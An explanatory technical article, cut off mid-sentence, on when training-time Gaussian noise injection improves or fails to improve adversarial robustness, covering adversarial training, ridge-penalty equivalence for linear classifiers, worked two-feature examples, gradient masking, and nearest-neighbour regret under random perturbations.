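# When training-time noise injection improves adversarial robustness, and when it backfires

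## Noise, attacks and the belief that training on them helps

Noise injection means adding small random changes to a machine-learning model's training inputs while leaving the correct answers unchanged. Researchers have long used it to help models cope with new data. They have also used it to defend against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input that someone chooses to make a model err. Whether it works as a defence depends on the model, the amount of training data, and the changes made to inputs after training.

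### Classifiers, errors and budgets

A classifier takes an input, given as a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed set. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point with 3,072 coordinates. The classifier divides the space of all such points into regions, one for each label, and the surface where two regions meet is the decision boundary. The classifier's clean error is the share of unmodified test inputs it gets wrong.

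Robust error is the share of test inputs that the model mislabels under at least one change the attacker is allowed to make, and robust accuracy is one minus that. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed. It means little unless the norm used to measure the change is also stated. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. Robust error is never lower than clean error, because the attacker may also leave the input unchanged.

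Suppose a classifier takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, computes the score 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, and returns "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" otherwise. It labels the point (0.5, 0.25) "cat", with a score of 0.5. The weights (0.6, 0.8) have length 1, so the point's L2 distance from the boundary is also 0.5, and an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.4 can't change the label. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.4 can lower both coordinates by 0.4, which reduces the score by 0.56 to −0.06 and changes the label to "dog".

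Now suppose the point moves a distance of 0.6 in a random direction. In two dimensions, this move crosses the boundary about one time in five, whereas an attacker with the same L2 budget would always succeed. In 3,072 dimensions, a random move of that length is far less likely to cross the boundary.

### Two ways to train on perturbed inputs

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ to lower its average loss L, a number that measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. For noise injection, the trainer draws a random vector η, adds it to the input x, keeps the label, and otherwise trains as usual. Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal for Gaussian noise as an average inside an average:

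$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)} \left[ L(\theta, x+\eta, y) \right]$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. Some practitioners draw new noise each time they use an image, and others store noisy copies alongside the originals.

Adversarial training puts a maximum where noise injection has the inner average. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the min-max form that is now standard:

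$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current model: find the allowed change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is training against that attack. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The procedure starts from a random point within the budget. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each coordinate whether raising it would raise the loss. It then moves every coordinate a small step α in the harmful direction, and if the result lies outside the budget, it projects it back to the nearest allowed point:

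$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left( x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y) \right)$$

After several such steps the trainer updates θ on the perturbed input with its correct label, and moves on to the next batch.

On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255, Mądry and colleagues trained a network against PGD attacks that took seven steps of size 2 and allowed an L∞ change of up to 8. The network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training, so the robust network's clean accuracy was 7.9 percentage points lower. PGD has not been proven to find the true maximum loss. The evidence that it does is that 100,000 random restarts on the same image ended at very similar losses.

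The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of the full size ε, so it needs less computation than PGD. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and trained networks against it. Mądry and colleagues later found that, when ε was large, networks trained this way overfit to the one-step attack and had no resistance to PGD.

### Why people expect noise to help

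One argument for noise injection is that training data should look like test data, so a model that will receive grainy pictures should be trained on grainy pictures. Xing, Song and Cheng (2020), in *Predictive Power of Nearest Neighbors Algorithm under Random Perturbation*, call it a natural idea to perturb the training data so that it has the same distribution as the test data. The argument is sound for random noise at test time, but an attacker doesn't draw changes from a Gaussian distribution, so applying it to attacks needs further support.

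Training on noisy inputs is supposed to make a network harder to attack by smoothing its decision boundary. A network can label a training point correctly but give a different label to a point a tiny distance away. Training on noisy copies penalises such switches, so it should push the boundary away from the training points and make it less jagged. The idea is older than the study of attacks on neural networks. In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, Bishop (1995) linked input noise to a penalty on models whose output changes steeply with the input. But Bishop was interested in better performance on new data, and claimed in the abstract only that noise improves it "in some circumstances".

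Zantedeschi and colleagues applied the argument to attacks. They said that adversarial training hardens a model in only a few directions, usually one per training input, and leaves it easy to fool in the others. Gaussian noise covers many directions and also trains the model to lower its confidence gradually as inputs move away from the data.

The belief soon appeared in standard software. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a library of attacks and defences, lists Gaussian augmentation as a defence and gives its independence from the attacker's strategy as an advantage. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) states that Gaussian noise can improve robustness, but that its effect "is not well understood".

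### Random and worst-case perturbations

The trouble with "many directions" is how many there are. Consider a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1 and a weight vector w of length 1. Add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to every coordinate. The length of the noise vector will be close to

$$\sigma\sqrt{n} = 0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$$

The score, however, changes only by w·η, a sum of 3,072 independent terms that partly cancel. Because the squared weights add up to 1, the sum's standard deviation is σ, or 0.1. Nearly all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary and has no effect on the label. An attacker can point a perturbation of the same L2 length entirely along w, which moves the score by 5.5, about 55 times the standard deviation under random noise.

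The L∞ case works the same way. Suppose all the weights have equal size and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.03 per coordinate. An attacker who chooses the sign of each change based on its weight shifts the score by about 1.7, while random signs typically shift it by 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues used this accumulation of tiny changes to explain why even simple linear models are easy to fool.

One can also run the calculation backwards, from errors in noise to the distance of the boundary. For a linear classifier that gets a share μ of noisy copies of an input wrong, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the distance to the nearest error as

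$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. So a classifier that survives 99% of random changes of length 5.5 still has an error less than a twentieth of that distance away.

The gap persists in neural networks, even though their boundaries aren't flat. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) derived the factor of √d for linear classifiers, where d now stands for the number of coordinates. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended it to boundaries that curve only slightly. It also covered the intermediate case, in which an attacker can search only within a random subspace of m dimensions and needs a change about √(d/m) times as long as the worst-case one. If m is 1% of d, the change needs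 to be only about ten times as long, which may still be too small to see.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, put the matter as a probability. If a flat boundary lies at distance ε from a point, and noise is uniform in a ball of radius δ around that point, the chance of crossing is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \varepsilon^2/\delta^2\right)^{n/2}$$

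That comes to about one in ten million for a CIFAR-10 image and a ball ten times as wide as the distance to the boundary.

They then tested networks that told two CIFAR-10 classes apart. In the median problem, a simple gradient attack fooled the network on about 90% of correctly classified test images. For each of those images, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the attack's length. When the radius was twice that length, at least one of the 2,000 changed the label for 0.17% of the images. The share rose to 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times. These last two figures are far higher than the flat-boundary formula allows, so either real boundaries are curved or the simple attack overstated the distance to them. Even so, noise has to be several times longer than an attack, with thousands of tries, before it changes the label on many of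 the images that the attack fools.

Goodfellow and colleagues judged training with zero-mean noise "very inefficient at preventing adversarial examples", because the noise's expected effect along any given direction is zero and most noisy copies are no harder than the original. They tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.25. A network with no defence misclassified 89.4% of attacked images. Training with a random change of plus or minus 0.25 to each pixel gave an error rate of 86.2%, and training with uniform noise in the same range gave 90.4%. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%, though against the same one-step attack used in training.

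Training on noise can still improve adversarial robustness, even if inefficiently. By the formula of Ford and colleagues, a linear classifier that keeps its error rate at 1% while σ rises from 0.1 to 0.4 must move its boundary from 0.23 to 0.93 away from the clean input. Large enough noise can therefore push the boundary outwards, provided the model learns to classify the noisy inputs accurately. Ford and colleagues found that training networks on Gaussian noise moderately improved their adversarial robustness, but by less than adversarial training did.

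### Measuring robustness, and gradient masking

Clean error is easy to measure by counting mistakes. Robust error depends on every change within the budget, and nobody can check them all for a neural network, so researchers run attacks instead. A successful attack proves that an input is vulnerable, but a weak attack can miss vulnerable inputs, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. Evaluators therefore prefer white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, to black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only the model's outputs or works from a substitute model.

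Gradient masking is the most common reason such measurements go wrong. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so if the gradient is missing, vanishingly small or random, PGD fails and the model looks robust, even though a better attack could still find adversarial perturbations. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on this effect. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other one partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not rely on it.

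Noise deserves particular suspicion because a defence that adds fresh noise at prediction time gives the attacker a different gradient on every try, which misleads an attack that relies on a single draw. The attacker can correct for this by averaging the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation. Noise used only during training doesn't cause this problem.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masking:

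- One-step attacks beat attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget fail on some inputs.
- Random search finds errors that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the attacker's success rate.

The absence of all five signs doesn't prove that a defence is robust, although later researchers began to treat it as proof. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Ford and colleagues offer a further check that needs no gradients, which is to test the defence on images with Gaussian noise. Several defences that had merely masked their gradients did no better on these images than an undefended network.

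### A puzzle from nearest neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) classifier avoids most of these complications. It stores the training points and gives a new input the majority label of the k stored points closest to it; 1-NN uses only the closest. Injecting noise means moving the stored points at random before using them.

Xing and colleagues studied k-NN on test inputs each moved a fixed distance ω in a random direction. (The noise vector of length 5.5 above corresponds roughly to ω = 5.5.) They measured regret, which is a classifier's error minus that of a stated best rule. That rule is usually the Bayes classifier, which picks the more probable label at each input and so has the lowest possible clean error. In this setting the training noise can match the test noise exactly, as it should according to the argument from matching data. Yet they proved that, for small ω and ever larger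 training sets, plain k-NN does as well as k-NN with injected noise. The proof covers only nearest neighbours and random noise, so it does not establish which other models benefit from injection, or against which perturbations.

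## A linear classifier trained with Gaussian noise

For a linear classifier, training on noise can help a great deal, and the algebra is short enough to show when.

### Noise as a penalty on the weights

Let the labels be +1 and −1, and let the classifier return the sign of the score w·x. The trainer chooses the weights w to minimise the squared loss (y − w·x)², which is small when the score is close to the label. Write r for the residual, y − w·x. Adding Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ in each coordinate turns the residual into r − w·η, and the average loss over the noise is

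$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\left[(r - w\cdot\eta)^2\right] = r^2 - 2r\,\mathbb{E}[w\cdot\eta] + \mathbb{E}\left[(w\cdot\eta)^2\right] = r^2 + \sigma^2\|w\|^2$$

The middle term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. The last term is the variance of w·η, which equals σ² times the sum of the squared weights, or σ²‖w‖². So training on unlimited noisy copies is the same as training on clean data with σ²‖w‖² added to the loss, which is the penalty used in ridge regression. With only a few stored copies per input, the match is approximate. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (2021) gives a similar result for linear rules applied to random transformations of the input, where the noise becomes a weighted ridge penalty as the number of copies tends to infinity.

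The derivation uses only the noise's mean and variance and the fact that its coordinates are uncorrelated. Uniform noise with the same variance, or a random plus or minus σ in every coordinate, would give the same penalty. Drawing the noise from a box instead of a ball therefore can't prepare a linear classifier for L∞ attacks.

It took researchers several attempts to get the general version of this result right. Matsuoka (1992) argued in *Noise injection into inputs in back-propagation learning* that noisy inputs help a neural network because they are equivalent to making it less sensitive to its inputs. *A comment on noise injection into inputs in backpropagation* (Chandran and Matsuoka, 1994) reports that Matsuoka accepted an objection to one of the assumptions. *Comments on "Noise injection into inputs in back propagation learning"* (Grandvalet and Canu, 1995) then corrected the calculation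 and the conclusions. Bishop traced the mistake to the second-order terms of a Taylor expansion and credited Webb with an earlier correct version.

Bishop's penalty initially includes first and second derivatives of the model's output, but he showed that the second derivatives drop out when the noise is small. For a linear score, the second derivatives are zero and the first derivatives are the weights, so the penalty is exact at any noise level. For a neural network, it is an approximation. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) write this approximation as a penalty on the curvature of the loss.

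### What a worst-case attack adds instead

An attacker with an L2 budget of ε can move the score by ε‖w‖ in either direction. The harmful direction is the one that makes the residual larger. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, prove that the resulting loss is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\left(r - w\cdot\delta\right)^2 = \left(|r| + \varepsilon\|w\|\right)^2 = r^2 + 2\varepsilon\|w\||r| + \varepsilon^2\|w\|^2$$

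If σ = ε, the first and last terms add up to the loss under noise. Ribeiro and Schön also show that the average worst-case loss is always between one and two times that sum. So a linear model with a low squared loss under noise of σ = ε can't have a very high squared loss under an L2 attack of size ε.

This is a better guarantee than the comparison of random and worst-case perturbations might suggest, but it requires a lot of noise. For a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = ε is about 55 times as long as the attacker's perturbation. In d dimensions, noise of the same length as the attack would add only ε²‖w‖²/d, which is negligible when d is large. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows a related result for linear regression with Gaussian inputs: the loss in performance from requiring a model to withstand all but a fixed share of random perturbations vanishes in the limit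 of many dimensions, but the gap between worst-case and clean performance doesn't.

The adversarial loss also has a term 2ε‖w‖|r|, which the noise loss lacks, so its penalty on the weights grows with the model's error on each point. For a single training point x of length 1 with label 1, and weights w = αx, the best α under noise is 1/(1 + σ²), so any noise pulls the score below the label. Under attack, the loss is the square of |1 − α| + ε|α|, so the best α is exactly 1 for every budget ε below 1 and exactly 0 for every budget above 1.

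Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, found the same abrupt behaviour in general. When a model has more weights than training points, adversarial training fits the training data perfectly at every budget below a threshold, while ridge regression does so only as its penalty shrinks to zero. A large enough budget makes all the adversarially trained weights exactly zero, whereas a larger ridge penalty only makes the weights smaller. Between these extremes, the two methods can be hard to tell apart. On records of 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each, the weights from L2 adversarial training changed with the budget in much the same way as the ridge weights changed with the penalty.

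The similarity depends on the attacker's norm. For an L∞ attack, the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁, replaces the length ‖w‖ in the formula, and adversarial training then resembles the lasso, a method that sets many weights to zero. Noise still penalises the squared L2 length. The difference is large in a case Ribeiro and Schön describe, where a model predicts an output from m weak features and the best rule for clean data gives each a weight of 1/√m. As m grows, the clean loss goes to zero. The L2 length of the weights stays at 1, so the noise penalty stays at σ², but ‖w‖₁ grows as √m, so the loss under L∞ attack grows without limit.

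### A worked example with two features

Users of a classifier care about its error rate, and squared loss is only a proxy for that. For two Gaussian classes, we can calculate the error rate directly. The figures in the example below are original calculations from the formulas, not published experimental results.

Suppose two equally common classes have their centres at (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1). The first feature varies around its centre with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.02. On clean inputs the second feature predicts the class better, because its centre lies five standard deviations from zero and the first feature's centre lies only two. But a shift of just 0.1 is enough to cancel the second feature.

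The best clean rule weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives

$$w = \left(\frac{1}{0.25},\ \frac{0.1}{0.0004}\right) = (4,\ 250)$$

For an input of the positive class, the score has a mean of 4 × 1 + 250 × 0.1 = 29 and a standard deviation of √29, or about 5.4. The score of a clean input falls below zero, causing an error, about four times in 100 million. However, the centre of the class is only 29/250, or about 0.12, from the decision boundary. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.2 lowers the score by 0.2 × 250 = 50, which raises the robust error to 99.995%.

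Noise with σ = 0.3 adds 0.09 to both variances. The weights that minimise the noisy squared loss are then, up to a common factor,

$$w = \left(\frac{1}{0.25+0.09},\ \frac{0.1}{0.0004+0.09}\right) \approx (2.94,\ 1.11)$$

The first feature loses about a quarter of its weight, and the second loses more than 99%. Only the change in proportions affects the labels, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged. The score now has a mean of 3.05 and a standard deviation of 1.47, so the clean error rises to 1.9%. But the attack lowers the score by only 0.2 × 3.14 = 0.63, so the robust error falls to 5.0%.

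No classifier of any kind could do much better against this attack. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives the rule with the lowest possible robust error for two such classes, as a step in a proof about transformers. If μ is the centre of the positive class and Σ is the covariance matrix, which here simply lists the two variances, the weights are

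$$w = (\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu, \qquad \text{where } \tau \text{ solves } \ \tau\,\|(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu\| = \varepsilon$$

Noise training gives weights of the same form, with σ² in place of τ. For an attack budget of 0.2, τ is about 0.0525, so the ideal noise level σ is about 0.23. The lowest possible robust error at that budget is 4.9%. With unlimited data, training with the right level of Gaussian noise therefore gives the best possible defence against L2 attacks on these classes, and adversarial training can at most match it.

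The table shows results for other noise levels. Its last column gives the error under a different attack, which can change only the first feature, by up to 0.5.

| Noise level σ | Weights | Clean error | Robust error, L2 budget 0.2 | Robust error, first feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 250) | under 0.001% | 99.995% | under 0.001% |
| 0.05 | (3.96, 34.5) | 0.02% | 41% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | (3.85, 9.62) | 0.6% | 7.8% | 6.8% |
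| 0.23 | (3.30, 1.88) | 1.7% | 4.9% | 13.3% |
| 0.3 | (2.94, 1.11) | 1.9% | 5.0% | 14.1% |
| 1 | (0.80, 0.10) | 2.1% | 5.2% | 15.3% |

Against the L2 attack, too little noise is far worse than too much. At σ = 0.05, the noise is more than twice the second feature's spread, but the attack still succeeds on 41% of inputs. At σ = 1, four times the ideal level, the robust error is only 0.3 percentage points above the minimum.

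The ideal σ would stay the same if each input had another 3,070 features with no information about the class. The noise vector would then have a length of nearly 13, more than 60 times the attacker's budget. Almost all of that noise would do nothing for robustness, as the argument about random directions predicts, but the small part on the fragile feature would still make the classifier rely on that feature less.

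### When noise does harm, or nothing

Under the attack on the first feature alone, every increase in noise makes matters worse. The clean rule barely uses that feature. A shift of 0.5 lowers its score by 2 out of 29, and the error stays below one in a million. The rule trained with σ = 0.3 relies almost entirely on the first feature, so the same attack raises its error to 14.1%. Noise training moved weight from the fragile feature to the sturdy one, which is a mistake if the attacker can reach only the sturdy one. (Attacks on the informative feature cause a separate problem for adversarial training when examples are few.)

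Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, state the best rule for any attack whose allowed changes form a symmetric convex set, a result they attribute to earlier work by Bhagoji and colleagues. The rule's weights are Σ⁻¹(μ − z), where z is the allowed shift that brings the class centre μ closest to zero, with each feature measured relative to its spread. Here the attacker can shift the first mean from 1 to 0.5, so the best weights are (2, 250). Training with noise of standard deviation 0.5 on the first feature and none on the second gives exactly the same weights. The problem with the noise in the table is that it covers both features equally, while the attack doesn't.

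If all features instead have the same variance s², noise training gives the weights μ/(s² + σ²), which point in the same direction as the noise-free weights μ/s². The classifier therefore labels every input as before, so neither clean nor robust error changes, whatever the attack. Against L2 attacks, the rule trained without noise is already the best one, so no improvement was possible. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) compares linear discriminant analysis, the classical method for such data, with an adversarially trained rule. Consistent with the result above, the classical method had better robust accuracy under L2 attacks, though mostly by a small margin.

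Against L∞ attacks, the best rule can be much more robust than the plain rule, but training with Gaussian noise closes none of that gap. In one example, the data have one strong feature with a mean of 2 and 400 weak ones with means of 0.1, all with variance 1, and the attacker can change every feature by up to 0.2. By the formula of Dan and colleagues, the best rule ignores the weak features, since the attacker can cancel them, and has a robust error of 3.6%. The plain rule uses all the features and has a robust error of 56%, which training with Gaussian noise leaves unchanged for any σ.

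More generally, noise changes the direction of the weights only if the informative features differ in variance (or, when features are correlated, if the class centre has components along axes of different variance). Kumano proves that ordinary training of a linear transformer falls short of the best robust error under L2 attack exactly when the same condition holds. These results assume unlimited data. In a small sample, the estimated variances differ by chance even when the true ones are equal, and a ridge penalty can help by damping those differences.

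Evidence from images is also mixed. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) tested ridge penalties of different strengths in kernel regression. This method fits a linear rule to transformed inputs, so the penalty isn't equivalent to adding noise to the pixels. Stronger penalties could improve accuracy under larger PGD attacks on small greyscale images of clothing, Japanese characters and handwritten digits. They gave no consistent benefit on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and no single strength was best for every dataset and attack size.

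### Noise as a remedy for corrupted labels

Noise can also protect a learner against an adversary who tampers with the training labels. *Robustly Learning Monotone Generalized Linear Models via Data Augmentation* (Zarifis, Wang et al., 2025) proves this for generalized linear models, which predict g(w·x), where g is a known function and w is a vector of weights. The inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, but the labels may be arbitrary. OPT is the average squared error of the best possible weights, and the goal is to find weights whose error is at most a constant multiple of OPT, plus a small tolerance.

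Their algorithm replaces each input x with

$$\tilde{x} = \rho x + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,z$$

where z is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is between 0 and 1, and keeps the label. It computes the gradient of the squared loss on these noisy inputs, turns the weight vector a little in the direction the gradient indicates, and then raises ρ slightly, so that the noise fades as training proceeds.

To see why this helps, suppose g is flat except for one steep step. An input is useful for correcting the direction of the weights only if it lies near the step for both the current weights and the true ones. When the two vectors are far apart, few inputs do, and corrupted labels can obscure the little information those inputs provide. Noise averages the slope of g over neighbouring inputs, which widens the step, so more inputs lie near it for both vectors. The ideal ρ is the cosine of the angle between the current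 and the true weights. That angle is unknown, so the algorithm starts with a rough but adequate guess and follows a fixed schedule that reduces 1 − ρ by about 0.8% per round.

Zarifis and colleagues used this method to obtain the first polynomial-time algorithm that comes within a constant factor of OPT for every increasing function g of bounded slope. The constant doesn't depend on the number of dimensions or the steepness of g. They call this kind of augmentation a "wild card" that sometimes helps and sometimes harms, and present their theorem as a case in which it provably helps.

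The robustness here is against an adversary who changes labels before training, and the guarantee covers only the average error on unmodified inputs. It does not limit the effect of adversarial perturbations to inputs later. After rescaling the problem, the algorithm keeps the weight vector at length 1 throughout, so an attacker with an L2 budget of ε can move the score w·x by up to ε, however much noise the trainer used.

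## Nearest neighbours tested on randomly perturbed inputs

Noise helps a linear classifier by moving weight from fragile features to robust ones. A nearest-neighbour rule has no weights, so noise can only move its stored points. Xing and colleagues worked out how much accuracy such a rule loses when its test inputs are randomly perturbed, and whether perturbing the stored points in the same way recovers any of that accuracy.

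### The two rules and the test

Each input has a label, 0 or 1, and p(x) is the probability that an input at x has label 1. The Bayes classifier's decision boundary is the surface where p(x) = ½. The learner has n clean training points in d dimensions. Each test input x is perturbed to x + δ, where δ is a vector of length ω in a random direction, and the correct label is still that of x.

Plain k-NN classifies x + δ by a vote among the closest clean stored points. The noise-injected version first moves every stored point by its own random vector of length ω, so the stored points have exactly the same distribution as the test inputs. The trainer may choose the best k for each rule separately.

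*Optimal weighted nearest neighbour classifiers* (Samworth, 2011) expressed the regret of nearest-neighbour rules on clean test inputs as a sum of two terms. Xing and colleagues then adapted the proof to include the perturbation. Both analyses assume that p and the density of the inputs vary smoothly near the boundary, and that p crosses ½ with a nonzero slope. The results are asymptotic in n, and the theorem on noise injection also assumes that ω shrinks towards zero as n grows.

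### Where the regret comes from

Only inputs near the boundary matter much, because mistakes elsewhere are rare once the training set is large. Mistakes near the boundary increase the error rate only slightly. Where p is 0.52, the Bayes classifier is wrong 48% of the time and the opposite label is wrong 52% of the time, so choosing the worse label raises the error rate there by only four percentage points.

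If k-NN's estimate of p is off by a small amount m, the rule picks the worse label only where p is within m of ½. The share of such inputs and the extra error on each are both proportional to m, so the regret is proportional to m².

For plain k-NN on perturbed inputs, the regret relative to the Bayes classifier on unperturbed inputs is approximately

$$\frac{C_1}{k} + C_2\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{4/d} + C_3\,\frac{\omega^2}{d}$$

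where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants that depend on the data near the boundary.

C₁/k is the variance term. Close to the boundary, each neighbour's label is nearly equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the share of 1s among k labels has a variance of about 1/(4k). With 100 neighbours, the estimate of p is typically off by 0.05 due to chance alone.

The term with (k/n)^(4/d) is the squared bias, which arises because the neighbours aren't at the test point. They fill a ball that holds a share k/n of the data, and in d dimensions its radius is proportional to (k/n)^(1/d). Neighbours on the side where p is higher largely offset those on the side where it is lower. The remaining bias is proportional to the square of the radius, or (k/n)^(2/d), and the regret depends on the square of that bias, which gives (k/n)^(4/d).

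The last term is the damage from the perturbation. Moving the input by δ changes p by roughly the slope of p times the part of δ that points along the slope. That change is zero on average, and its variance is the squared slope times ω²/d. The division by d reflects the familiar fact that a random direction in many dimensions runs almost parallel to the boundary. (An attacker who knew p and chose each direction would make this term 2d times as large, once ω outweighs the other errors.)

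All three constants grow with the number of inputs near the boundary, but they depend differently on the slope of p. C₁ is large when p crosses ½ slowly, because a small error in the estimate then affects a wide band of inputs. A steep crossing makes C₃ large, because moving an input a short distance can take it from a region where one label is likely to a region where the other is.

### The phase transition

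A larger k reduces the variance and increases the bias. The two are of the same order when 1/k equals (k/n)^(4/d), which gives k = n^(4/(d+4)) and a regret of order n^(−4/(d+4)). Samworth proves that the best k and its regret on clean inputs have these orders.

The perturbation term doesn't contain k, so the trainer can't reduce it by choosing a different number of neighbours. It becomes noticeable when ω² is as large as the regret that would remain without it:

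$$\omega^2 \approx n^{-4/(d+4)}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \omega \approx n^{-2/(d+4)}$$

When ω is below this order, the regret shrinks with n as fast as it does on clean inputs, and when ω is above it, the regret grows as ω². Xing and colleagues call this change a phase transition, but it is sharp only in the limit. For any finite training set, the sum of the three terms rises smoothly with ω.

With five dimensions and a million training points, and ignoring constants, the best k is about 460, the regret on clean inputs is of order 0.002, and the transition comes at an ω of about 0.05. At ω = 0.01, ω² is 0.0001 and makes little difference, but at ω = 0.1 it is 0.01, nearly five times the clean regret.

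These rates are informative only when the data has few dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so halving n^(−4/(d+4)) would take 2⁷⁶⁹ times as many training points. Images don't fill the whole space, so k-NN can do better on them than this rate implies.

Could a cleverer classifier avoid the damage from ω? Xing and colleagues address this with a second pair of theorems under weaker conditions. A parameter α limits how abruptly p may change: moving an input by a small distance r may change p by at most r^α. A parameter β limits how many inputs lie near the boundary: the share with p within t of ½ must be at most proportional to t^β. The regret of k-NN is then at most of the order of the larger of

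$$\omega^{\alpha(\beta+1)} \quad \text{and} \quad n^{-\alpha(\beta+1)/(2\alpha+d)}$$

For α up to 1, no classifier can guarantee a better order over all problems of this kind. The proof of the part involving ω uses data in which small regions with opposite majority labels lie close together. A perturbed input that lands between two such regions could have come from either, and no rule can determine which. The lower bound holds only up to α = 1, while the three-term formula assumes p has second derivatives. That may be why the published abstract says only that the regret of k-NN "heuristically matches" the best achievable rate.

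### Pre-processed 1-NN as a perturbed query

The same transition occurs in a method that adds no noise. Searching for one neighbour is faster than searching for many, but a single label is unreliable. In *Achieving the time of 1-NN, but the accuracy of k-NN*, Xue and Kpotufe (2017) proposed computing the neighbours' votes in advance. The method takes a subsample of the training points, replaces each label with the k-NN estimate at that point, and then predicts with 1-NN. Combining the predictions from a few such subsamples gives an accuracy of the same order as k-NN's.

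Xing and colleagues treat this method as k-NN with a perturbed test input, because its prediction for x is the k-NN prediction at the stored point nearest to x. Even if the method keeps every training point, that nearest point is typically at a distance of order n^(−1/d) from x, so the method has a built-in perturbation ω of that order. When d is greater than 4, this ω exceeds the transition level n^(−2/(d+4)), and the regret is of order n^(−2/d). For ten dimensions and a million points, that rate is 0.063, compared with 0.019 for k-NN.

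This doesn't contradict Xue and Kpotufe's guarantee, because the assumptions differ. If α is at most 1, ordinary k-NN converges more slowly, and the loss from a built-in ω of n^(−1/d) is always smaller than k-NN's own regret. The pre-processed rule falls behind only on smoother problems, because it can't exploit the smoothness as k-NN can.

The penalty was modest in experiments. On MNIST digits, with 128 to 4,096 training images, pre-processed 1-NN made about 17% more errors than k-NN. On a set of credit-card clients with 23 attributes, the error rate was 19.0% for pre-processed 1-NN and 18.9% for k-NN.

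### The equivalence theorem

To judge whether noise injection helps, we have to separate the errors caused by perturbation that training could prevent from those it couldn't. Xing and colleagues therefore measured regret against the best possible classifier given only the perturbed inputs, instead of the Bayes classifier on unperturbed inputs.

That rule depends on a different probability, p̃(z), which is the probability that the label is 1 given that the perturbed input is at z. The best rule returns 1 wherever p̃(z) is above ½. The same distinction appears in the study of measurement error. In *Nonparametric Prediction in Measurement Error Models*, Carroll, Delaigle and Hall (2009) treat prediction from a future input that is observed inaccurately, where the goal is to estimate the average outcome given the inaccurate reading rather than the true value. One would expect the noise-injected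 rule to do better, because k-NN with noisy stored points estimates p̃ directly, whereas plain k-NN estimates p.

But the best rule for perturbed inputs also makes more errors than the Bayes classifier on clean ones. In the proof, the difference is C₃ω²/d plus terms of order ω⁴. The C₃ω²/d term is also the whole perturbation term in the regret of plain k-NN. To leading order, then, the perturbation adds no more error to plain k-NN than to the best possible rule.

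What remains for either version of k-NN is the variance and the bias. Xing and colleagues prove that, with the best k for each, the ratio of the two regrets tends to 1 as n grows and ω shrinks, provided that ω³ is at most of order n^(−4/(d+4)). The condition can also be written as

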